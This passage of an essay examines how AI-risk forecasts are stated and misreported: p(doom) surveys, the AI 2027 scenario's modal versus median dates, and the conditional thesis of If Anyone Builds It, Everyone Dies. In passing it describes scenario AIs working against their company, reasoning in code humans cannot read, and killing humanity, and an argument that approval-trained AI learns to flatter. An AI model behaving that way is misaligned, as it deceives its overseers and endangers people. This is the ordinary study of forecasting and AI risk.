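| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
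| Median AI expert in the tournament | 3% | Human extinction | 2100 | None stated |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hinton's figure beside Hubinger's as though Hinton had held the same position for years. But an undated 10% may cover centuries, while Hubinger meant the next ten years. The chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54% if every decade until then carried a 10% risk, but it might be barely above 10% if nearly all the danger came in the decade when superintelligence arrived. Hinton has since given a dated figure. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as calling a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and adding that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

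Williams's 70% and Irving's 50%, both from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), are also hard to compare. Williams's figure applies only if the world neither regulates AI nor slows down, so Williams could be less worried overall than Irving. A reader who accepts the 70% but gives that scenario a 30% chance gets a 21% chance of extinction from it, and still has to estimate the risk in the remaining cases.

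The event being estimated also varies, especially when it is called a "catastrophe". A 2026 panel of the Forecasting Research Institute considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article. In the MIT study that IDM reported, losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. The 272 experts in that study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. These probabilities are not p(doom)s, because they include outcomes that would kill nobody.

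A writer can state a forecast's event, date and condition in one sentence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would backslide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. A reader who quotes only "25%" leaves out all three details.

Within days of Hubinger giving his estimate in September 2026, a summary in the Los Angeles Times misstated it. He had written of a chance above 10% "within the next decade", and the article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly. The summary above the article changed the period to "this decade", which left about four years instead of ten. The shorter deadline may have come from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI believed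 "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon's statement was a claim about what was possible by that deadline, whereas Hubinger's was a forecast.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) instead weakened the claim, despite its alarming headline. It reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Because even one in a billion is a non-zero chance, the phrase reduced a forecast to little more than a claim of possibility.

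### When a small credence says more than "possible"

Giving human extinction from AI a 5% chance is a far stronger claim than saying AI could cause it. A 5% chance is 15,000 times the lightning figure in the answer-format experiment. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, which people often cite as reassuring, is more than a thousand times the lightning figure. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this absurdly high, comparing it with the risks people normally accept.

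A number adds information only if its author would stand by its rough size. Carlsmith's estimate was unstable, but it moved between 1% and 10%, which still excluded one in a million. Someone who would say 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 20 million when asked for odds has told readers little more than that they are unwilling to say zero. Yudkowsky, whose credence is high, objects to the p(doom) question itself.

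Some uses of a survey don't need precise credences. Grace notes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about it destroying humanity. Thousands of researchers gave that outcome a substantial chance, which refutes the assumption even if they are all poor forecasters. Setting policy requires much more precise figures. IDM reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and the 2024 median is exactly 10%. But AI Impacts didn't ask about any specific five-year period, so the survey can't show whether its respondents think the risk has reached that threshold.

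## A scenario read as a forecast in AI 2027

Readers can see that a survey credence is an estimate, but they have to look outside a scenario's story to learn how likely its authors think it is. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how companies might build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Several newspapers took the title to mean that the authors confidently expected this to happen in 2027, although the authors' median dates were later.

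### The story and its labels

The story follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, starting in mid-2025 and going almost month by month in 2027. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of its best model. In March OpenBrain has a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. Each generation of AI then helps to build the next, and by December there is a superintelligence.

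In the autumn a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that seems to be working against the company, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using it, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design and people keep control of their AI.

Like Bostrom's paperclip story, most of AI 2027 is in the present tense and has no hedges. The hedges are in the text around the story. The foreword calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, which suggests a forecast, but also calls it "one of many possible futures", which suggests a claim about what is possible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio combines the two in a recommendation printed beside the foreword, where he calls the work a "scenario-type prediction".

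Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues gave the scenario its most useful label in their first footnote. They wrote that they disagreed somewhat about dates, that their median for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". The *median* is the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, and the *mode* is the single date they thought most likely.

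AI 2027 gives further warnings in boxes in the text. One says that the scenario mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026, and that its guesses after that are much less grounded. AI 2027 describes the speed of progress during 2027 as roughly a median guess, but says it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The story therefore combines a modal date with a median speed. Another box says that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in fairly readable English, whereas those in the story use an internal code that people can't follow. Readable reasoning would make misbehaviour easier to notice, and the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

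AI 2027 also comes with separate forecasts of dates, computing power, AI goals and the speed of progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first superhuman coder will arrive, assuming no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The estimates are conditional, so anyone who thinks such an interruption likely should expect a superhuman coder later than these dates.

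### Which year the authors expected

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024, when the team started its first draft. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a correction by Kokotajlo's non-profit, AI Futures Project, gives the medians at publication as 2028 for him and 2031 for Eli Lifland, the forecaster who had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report. The modal year was 2027.

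A median of 2028 means Kokotajlo gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The median alone doesn't show whether that chance was 45% or 25%. Similarly, a modal year doesn't show how much more likely that year is than the next.

The forecasters differed more widely on superhuman coders, which in the story arrive before AGI. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives medians of 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland, and 2033 for FutureSearch, the forecasting company that worked with them on the appendix. Lifland's models had produced medians of 2027 and 2028, but he chose a later date because he thought they might have left something out.

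An invented forecast shows how one person can hold a mode of 2027 and a much later median.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Probability that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 6% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| 2032–2040 | 23% | 77% |
| After 2040, or never | 23% | – |

This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, so 2027 is the mode of her forecast. But she gives it only a 16% chance, and she thinks there is a 78% chance that AGI will come later or not at all. Her cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2031, which is her median. She could truthfully title a story "AI 2027" and still bet heavily against AGI arriving that year.

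Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely date but can't arrive before today. Lifland gave more specific reasons in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. His original model extended a trend from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. He gave a 45% chance that each doubling of this length would take less time than the last, 45% that the doublings would stay steady, and 10% that they would slow down. Full automation of coding could come very soon if the doublings speed up, but it may take much longer if they don't, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and staff at the present rate into the 2030s.

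Dates like these also move when nothing surprising happens. Suppose 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI, and the forecaster in the table learns nothing else. She removes those two years and scales up the remaining probabilities. Her mode becomes 2028, and her median moves from 2031 to about 2034 if she spreads the 23% evenly over 2032–2040. A newspaper could report that she had delayed her prediction by three years, when she had only removed two years that she always thought would probably pass without AGI.

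### One likely step after another

The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. Lifland said on AXRP that they had tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, such as the date, whether the AI's goals would match its makers', and how far the government would get involved. They then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AI a particular set of goals, and he thought they had put the probability of the set they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

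Details like that quickly make the whole story improbable, for the same reason that Carlsmith's overall estimate was lower than his credence in any one premise. If a story's year has a 16% chance of being right and its account of the AI's goals has a 15% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 2.4%. Requiring the weights to be stolen in February as well lowers it further. Readers should therefore expect most of the particulars to be wrong, even if AI 2027 is right about the general course of events. This is no reason to reject the story, since whatever does happen will also be full of details that nobody would have thought likely.

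Choosing the most likely event at each point also makes a story too calm. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that "some super crazy thing happens". A writer who chose the most likely outcome for each month would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few of these events. He also saw why a writer might leave them out, since any particular war or scandal would probably be far-fetched and critics could say so.

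The same method can make a story too fast. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage will have the project finish in two years, which has only a 36% chance of happening. There is a 48% chance that exactly one stage is slow, so the most likely total is 11 years, which is also the median. The two-year story is still the most likely single sequence, because the 48% is split evenly between a slow first stage and a slow second one.

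A war or strict regulation could delay AI progress by many years, while a breakthrough might bring it forward by only one or two. For this reason, one sympathetic reviewer thought the AI 2027 scenario was unrealistically smooth. He compared it to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time, and predicted that it would look too fast in hindsight because some unlikely event it left out would have happened.

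In a forum discussion of AI 2027, a commenter pointed out that repeatedly choosing the most likely next step doesn't give the most likely date. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had meant "mode" to refer only to the most likely year for a superhuman coder, and that a mode wasn't well defined for most other choices in the story. This is a fair answer about the title, since the team had separate forecasts of the date. But the footnote applies the word to the whole scenario, so readers could reasonably think AI 2027 presents its whole plot as the most likely one.

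### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the longer version comes true only if everything in the shorter one does too. People often judge the longer version more probable anyway, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy*. In a 1982 study, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability.

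The break in relations is easier to imagine when the invasion supplies a reason for it. Some of AI Impacts' respondents may have done something similar when they gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher probability than another group gave extinction from AI advances of any kind.

*AI 2027* gives reasons for its events throughout. The claim "an AI company loses control of its systems by 2030" is more probable than a version in which spies steal the company's model, its lead over China shrinks to two months, its leaders therefore ignore their safety team, and it loses control by 2030. But the longer version explains why a company would be so reckless, and a reader who had wondered about that may come away thinking a loss of control more likely than before.

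AI 2027 was meant to have some of this effect. Lifland said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. That can be a good reason to write one. If a reader had dismissed a loss of control only because she couldn't picture it, the story may correct her mistake. She should then raise her estimate of the chance of losing control by any route, but still think this route unlikely. But a reader who believes in the February theft because it explains later events has committed the fallacy.

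AI 2027 has a second ending partly because, Lifland said, the team worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also wanted to show what success might look like, and found this hard to write. They tried for a while to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe, but every version needed international politics they found unrealistic. In the good ending they published, people get through with a good deal of luck. So a reader who takes the two endings as equally likely will think the team more hopeful than they were.

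### The newspapers and the correction

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on December 31, 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* had. Newspapers reported this as an expert postponing doom. In January 2026 the group published a correction, which sorts the errors it found into the kinds shown here.

| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared the old mode with a new median or median-based date | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
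|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | – | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | – | – |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Washington Post | – | Yes | Yes |

Comparing a forecaster's earlier mode with his later median can overstate how far he changed his mind. Kokotajlo's mode in April 2025 was 2027, and his median in January 2026 was December 2030, about three and a half years later. His median had moved by only about two and a half years, from 2028, and his mode by one or two, to what Lifland later described as "around 2028, 2029". Comparing the year in the title with Lifland's new median, January 2035, gives a delay of more than seven years, though neither man had changed his mind by that much.

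"Median" was ambiguous because the model has many uncertain settings. One way to get a median date is to run the model thousands of times with different settings and take the median of the results. Another is to give every setting its median value and run the model once. AI Futures Project warned that the two dates can differ significantly, as they do in the two-stage project, where each stage has a median of one year but the whole project has a median of 11 years. The website showed the second kind of date. It also used Lifland's settings by default, and several reporters evidently missed the explanation in the corner of the page.

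Inc gave its article the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". This misstates the scenario, where superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and people die in 2030 in only one of the two endings. It misrepresents what the authors believed even more. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. His median for AGI was 2031, so even if he had been certain that any such AI would be misaligned, he could hardly have put the chance of human extinction from AI by then above 25%. The Guardian marked the outcome as possible in its headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

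The group accepted part of the blame. It called comparing modes with medians wrong "but tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It made Kokotajlo's settings the website's default, since reporters assumed the displayed settings were his anyway, and published a fuller table of forecasts with modes and medians in separate columns. In December it had also replaced a graph in *AI 2027* because the team had drawn the original curve incorrectly, and the curve wasn't an actual output of its model.

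The most visible change was a paragraph in the foreword of *AI 2027*, dated 22 November 2025, in which the authors write that they "don't know exactly when AGI will be built", that 2027 was their modal year, and that their medians were somewhat longer. This moved the footnote's content to where every reader would see it. The paragraph had been there for more than a month when the new model came out, but the articles that followed still contained the errors. Reporters may have worked from the title and earlier coverage.

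One reader of the correction recommended that the group choose its words more consistently and suggested "words of estimative probability", the subject of Kent's essay. Kent's table would help with a phrase like "substantial chance", but not with a bare year, which readers can take for a mode, a median or a deadline. Writing "16% in 2027, and 50% by 2031" would have prevented most of these mistakes.

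### Whether the title was misleading

Critics objected to the title because people take the date in a prediction to be the one its author expects. By April 2025 most of the forecasters' medians for AGI or even for superhuman coders were later than 2027, so the title gave a false impression that only a footnote corrected. Some readers also thought the title played to the hype around AI.

One of the authors replied that the team had considered pushing the story back about a year. They decided against it because it would have taken a lot of work and "didn't really change any of the implications", though they would have rewritten the scenario if their forecasts had made 2027 implausible. The author had also explained the difference between mode and median to Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and hadn't expected people to make so much of it. Lifland admitted on AXRP that the name had made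 people focus on the date more than the team expected. He still thought many of them had learned the right lesson, that AGI "could happen quickly".

The reply is convincing about policy, because a government that would prepare for AGI in 2028 should prepare in much the same way for a 16% chance of it in 2027. The scenario also had to be set in some year, and since its authors disagreed about the timing, no other year seems clearly better.

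But the reply doesn't show that the title communicated the forecast well. The authors said that they aimed for predictive accuracy, and that concrete predictions would let people "evaluate years later who was right". Readers who do so will check the year first. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, many of them will count the forecast as a failure, while the authors can point out that their medians were already later than 2027 when they published. It is reasonable both to invite that check and to point to the later medians, but the authors needed to explain in advance how the two fitted together, and a line under the title would have been enough. "Could happen quickly" is also a much weaker claim than "best guess", so a reader who took only Lifland's lesson from the scenario would have missed its forecast.

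### Forecasts since publication

Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025. In November 2025 he said events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and by January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model, and then to 2035.

AXRP released its interview with Lifland in August 2026 but recorded it months earlier, and his figures seem to predate an update the group published in April. He gave Kokotajlo's median for AGI as about 2030 and his own as 2035, "maybe 2034 soon". He thought both medians might already be a little late, because Anthropic had since released a stronger model and reported rapid revenue growth from its coding tool. Both men thought 2028 or 2029 was the most likely year, and Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

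Lifland also warned against subtracting one median from another. His median for the full automation of coding was 2032, three years before his median for AGI, but his median for the time between the two events was about 1.25 years. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, which pushes the median date for AGI back by more than the median gap.

In the same conversation he said the group's next scenario, then unfinished, was at least partly a recommendation, in which the US government acts as the group hopes it would. By the time AXRP released the interview, the group had published *AI 2040*. If he meant that scenario, readers need to know whether it is a prediction at all before they ask whether the year in its title is a mode or a median.

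## A conditional without a number in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, has no date, number or hedge in its title, unlike *AI 2027*, whose date many readers took too literally. "It" is superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes that line near the start.

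The book's title leaves out part of the condition. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes the full thesis, that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he mentioned both the methods and the lack of understanding before he said yes.

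The thesis therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence that people build in a very different way, after learning how to control its goals. But "anything remotely like" is vague. If somebody built a superintelligence and everyone survived, a defender of the book could say that the builders must have used new techniques. To rule out that defense, the authors would have to specify in advance how different techniques must be to fall outside the thesis.

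### Three separate claims

In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to one of the book's critics, MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms distinguishes the title's thesis from two other claims in the book. One is that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods. The other is that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the thesis as "an easy call". Harms says that whether people will build superintelligence soon is not an easy call.

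Yudkowsky and Soares hedge their statements about timing but not their thesis. According to BroBible, they say that superintelligence "could" be two or five years away and that they would "be surprised" if it were still more than 20 years away.

Someone who accepts the thesis still has to estimate how likely the "if" part is. Suppose four readers each think the thesis is 95% likely to be right, but disagree about whether anyone will build a superintelligence with present methods.

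| Chance that someone builds it with present methods | Chance that everyone dies as a result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 86% |

Each overall risk is the first number multiplied by 0.95. A full forecast would also include the risk from a superintelligence built with better methods. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that one will be built, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, her estimate of the overall risk rises by 4 percentage points.

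The same calculation can also recover the conditional credence from an unconditional p(doom), but it requires the probability that someone builds superintelligence as well. The forum post *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives its author's p(doom) as about 80%, and attributes most of the other 20% to the US government preventing anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If prevention accounts for 15 of those 20 points, the probability that someone builds it is 85%, and the credence that everyone dies if someone builds it is about 94% (80 / 85).

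A successful ban would make a superintelligence less likely to be built, but it would not change the thesis about what happens if one is. Harms says that he and his colleagues predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope", and he dislikes hearing people say that their p(doom) is low because humanity might stop. Their arithmetic is sound, but if a government took the low figure as a reason not to act, it would remove the main reason the figure was low.

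The policy claim needs premises of its own, such as that governments could enforce a ban and that it would do more good than harm. In an earlier article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. A reader could accept the book's thesis but think such a ban unenforceable, or give the thesis only a 10% chance of being right and still want the ban because of what is at stake.

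### What reviewers did with the "if"

Some reviewers kept the condition. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything and that, according to the book, life on Earth will end "if they succeed". BroBible printed the full thesis but changed "if" to "once" in its headline, which makes superintelligence sound inevitable.

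Reason's reviewer went further, writing that the authors believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" that will "inevitably kill everyone". The second "inevitably" is a fair reading of an unhedged "everyone dies", but the first is a mistake, since the authors are campaigning to stop people from building such machines and would have no reason to campaign if they thought the machines were inevitable.

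Reviewers also supplied the missing probability. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) attributed to the authors the claim that building superintelligence with current techniques would "almost certainly" kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, stated the condition in his *Book Review* and said that he himself would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agreed.

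### "Numbers should come from numbers"

In his 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, written long before the book, Yudkowsky advised against inventing probabilities without some decent basis. He thought the laws of probability always hold, but that people often can't do the calculations the laws require. Someone trying to catch a ball, for example, does better by relying on instinct than by calculating a probability for each place it might land. His rule was "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that expressing a gut feeling as "one in a thousand" doesn't make it a measurement.

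Yudkowsky's main example was an argument against switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. A speaker at a conference had given at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers showing it was safe contained a mistake, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying these gives one in a million. Yudkowsky objected to the "air of authority" that the numbers gave the argument, but not to the argument that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knew what would happen then.

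Yudkowsky also thought the numbers hid how the argument worked. The speaker seemed to suggest that more analysis could make the collider safe enough to use. But any further paper might also be wrong, so he expected the same people to give the same figures whatever physicists published. He put the probability of this at 75%, apparently as a joke. He would rather have debated the general rule that people should ban physics experiments whenever the arguments for their safety aren't absolutely certain, because debating it would make people think of more past cases and consequences.

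Yudkowsky admitted that avoiding numbers left him with an inconsistency. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him far more than the Large Hadron Collider did. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He declined to adjust either judgement just to make them match, since two judgements can be consistent and both be wrong. But he accepted that putting numbers on feelings can expose such inconsistencies, and that almost any real numerical basis is better than a vague feeling.

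The 2008 rule explains why the book's title doesn't include "95%". Leaving out "probably" was a separate decision, since Yudkowsky said in the same essay that he generally used words like "maybe", "probably" and "surely" where others might invent a percentage.

### The case against p(doom)

Yudkowsky made a more specific complaint in a thread on X, which the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom)s. He gave five reasons to stop:

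- The probability of doom depends on what people do, so a useful figure has to be conditional on some action.
- People who give the same number may have completely different ideas of how events will go.
- Such numbers are very rough, and forcing intuitions into that form may damage a person's thinking.
- Most people have never had the basic training in forecasting that would make their numbers meaningful.
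- People use the number like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without social pressure.

The first reason supports making conditional claims, as the book does, but it isn't a reason to avoid putting numbers on them. The table of four readers illustrates the second reason. The reader in the top row gets an overall risk of about 5%, the same as Carlsmith's original estimate. But she thinks superintelligence is unlikely to be built and nearly always fatal if it is, while he thought dangerous systems were fairly likely and catastrophe was avoidable. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses "p(doom)" to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone, and that many others include nuclear war and climate change.

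Yudkowsky suggested asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction, instead of their p(doom). Several LessWrong users thought this question was no better. 1a3orn agreed that p(doom) has many problems, including that people use it to decide whom to ignore, but asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant and why there should be only one. Like p(doom), a person's answer also depends on how they expect AI to develop, so it may not reveal much about those expectations. Another commenter pointed out that any policy only changes the probability of extinction, and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted to reduce it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

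One reply compared this last objection to asking how to fix a door, being told to replace the hinge, and complaining that a new hinge only *probably* fixes doors. That comparison is weak. A better one, from another commenter, is asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Nobody could have guaranteed that result, and it would have been more useful to ask which policies best supported peace.

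Another commenter defended p(doom) more directly, saying it was "totally reasonable" to ask about the probability of an AI takeover. The commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss that risk without ever giving an overall estimate, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. In practice, the commenter found conditional numbers most useful, such as the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question mainly as a way to start a conversation. Someone working on advanced AI who answers below 1% may not know the arguments, while with someone who answers 80%, the conversation can move on to what they should do.

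Other users shared Yudkowsky's suspicion of numbers. One compared a credence to an average, because two people who both report an average of "seven" will probably think they agree, although their data may have nothing in common. The same user avoided putting numbers in posts because about half the comments would then be about the number. Neel Nanda had refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures made them seem more important than they were. On another occasion he gave a lower limit of 10%.

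A user called Orthonormal thought Yudkowsky had helped to start the habit of asking about p(doom) by writing about survival in log odds in "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky replied that he was writing about changing the odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. But calling survival "unattainable" was bound to make people ask how unlikely he thought it was. One commenter remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking about p(doom) before the post appeared, so it can't have been the only cause.

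### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed the book and thought its authors far too confident. He listed five things that might prevent disaster and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
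| More sophisticated alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He found even a 2.6% risk alarming. He called it "totally fucking insane", thought readers were more likely to die this way than in a car accident, and wanted the world to do much more about the danger. He separately estimated an 8% chance that people would use AI to cause a similar catastrophe.

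The 2.6% is his overall risk from misaligned AI, not his credence in the book's thesis. The thesis is only about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods. If nobody builds one, or people first invent better methods, or a near miss makes them stop until they have solved the problem, the condition isn't met and the thesis hasn't failed. So only the second and fifth rows apply to the thesis. On his figures, a superintelligence built with present methods has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has an 80% chance of being able to defeat humanity, which implies a 24% credence in the thesis.

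This figure is rough because he estimated the last row on the assumption that everything above it had failed. If his "more sophisticated" methods still count as remotely like present ones, the third row applies too and the figure falls to about 7%. Either way, he thinks the thesis is probably false, but comparing his 2.6% with the authors' near-certainty exaggerates their disagreement.

Harms objected that the 2.6% was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, the complaint Soares had made about Carlsmith's report. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and had made each probability conditional on the earlier failures, but he had also defended his total by saying that, on an "outside view", many of the steps were uncertain. Harms showed how this reasoning can go wrong with an example that leads to the opposite conclusion. If someone asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026,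 then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and decides that 99% feels reasonable for each year, the chance of surviving the whole century is 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

Harms also listed ways to reach catastrophe that the five stages leave out. One hostile superintelligence might hold humanity hostage even if most others were friendly. People might gradually lose control to AI systems that outcompete them, or something might happen that nobody has thought of. Misuse also belongs on the list, because the title would still be true if someone used a superintelligence to kill everyone. If the 8% for misuse and the 2.6% don't overlap, they add up to nearly 11%.

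These objections are good reasons to distrust the total, but they don't show which of the five probabilities is wrong. Harms mainly disputes the one in the second row. Bentham's Bulldog thought that rewarding AI systems for behaviour people like would tend to produce systems people like, and that existing models were already nice and friendly. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that today's systems seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He also argues that training an AI on human approval teaches it to say what people want to hear, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

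If Harms is right about this, the total risk is much higher. Reducing both alignment rows from 70% to 10% raises it from 2.6% to 23%. It goes no higher because Bentham's Bulldog still thinks people would probably react to a near miss in time. Anyone defending near-certainty also has to argue against that.

### What an unhedged claim tells a reader

Harms also thought that the charge of overconfidence misunderstood the book. As he reads it, Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing for the thesis itself, a claim about superintelligence, and not that readers should believe it with more than 90% probability. If a book doesn't contain conclusive evidence for an idea, he wrote, that is a problem with the reader's evidence and not with the idea.

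This distinction is valid but limited. If an engineer says a bridge will collapse when a lorry crosses it, her claim is about the bridge, and it is true or false regardless of how sure she felt. A critic who objects only to her confidence hasn't shown that the bridge is safe.

But listeners can infer something about her confidence from her statement. She couldn't sensibly say "It will collapse, though it probably won't." If people later learned that she had put the chance at 55%, they would feel misled, even if the bridge did collapse. People often hedge even when the odds are overwhelming. Before the draw, most of us would tell a friend that her lottery ticket will "almost certainly" lose, although its chance of winning may be one in many millions. An unhedged claim therefore suggests very high confidence, but doesn't specify whether that means 95% or 99.9%.

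That suggestion is accurate for the authors. Harms says they are very pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and failed to find any. But he thinks a non-expert who finishes this short, introductory book as pessimistic as its authors is probably "making an error", because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from a single book.

That is good advice, but readers can't get it from the title. They see a flat statement that everyone will die, yet Harms expects them to believe something weaker. His own explanation would be a useful epistemic-status note because it covers where the authors' confidence comes from and how much of it the book can justify.

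Raemon and Mowshowitz accept the thesis with less confidence than Yudkowsky and Soares. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) called the book's title "probably true" and wrote that the authors could reasonably be more confident, given what they knew. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the thesis because he gives it well under an even chance, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what would happen, not only about how sure they should be.

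### Showing that it could and showing that it must

Bentham's Bulldog's other main complaint was that the book's arguments often established only that a disaster was possible. He said that a story in which something happens should convince a reader only that it isn't logically impossible, which is a long way from being 99.9% sure that it will happen. Kraus (2025) makes a related criticism in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

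Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) press this objection hardest in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world. They complain that one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment contains an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real AI systems.

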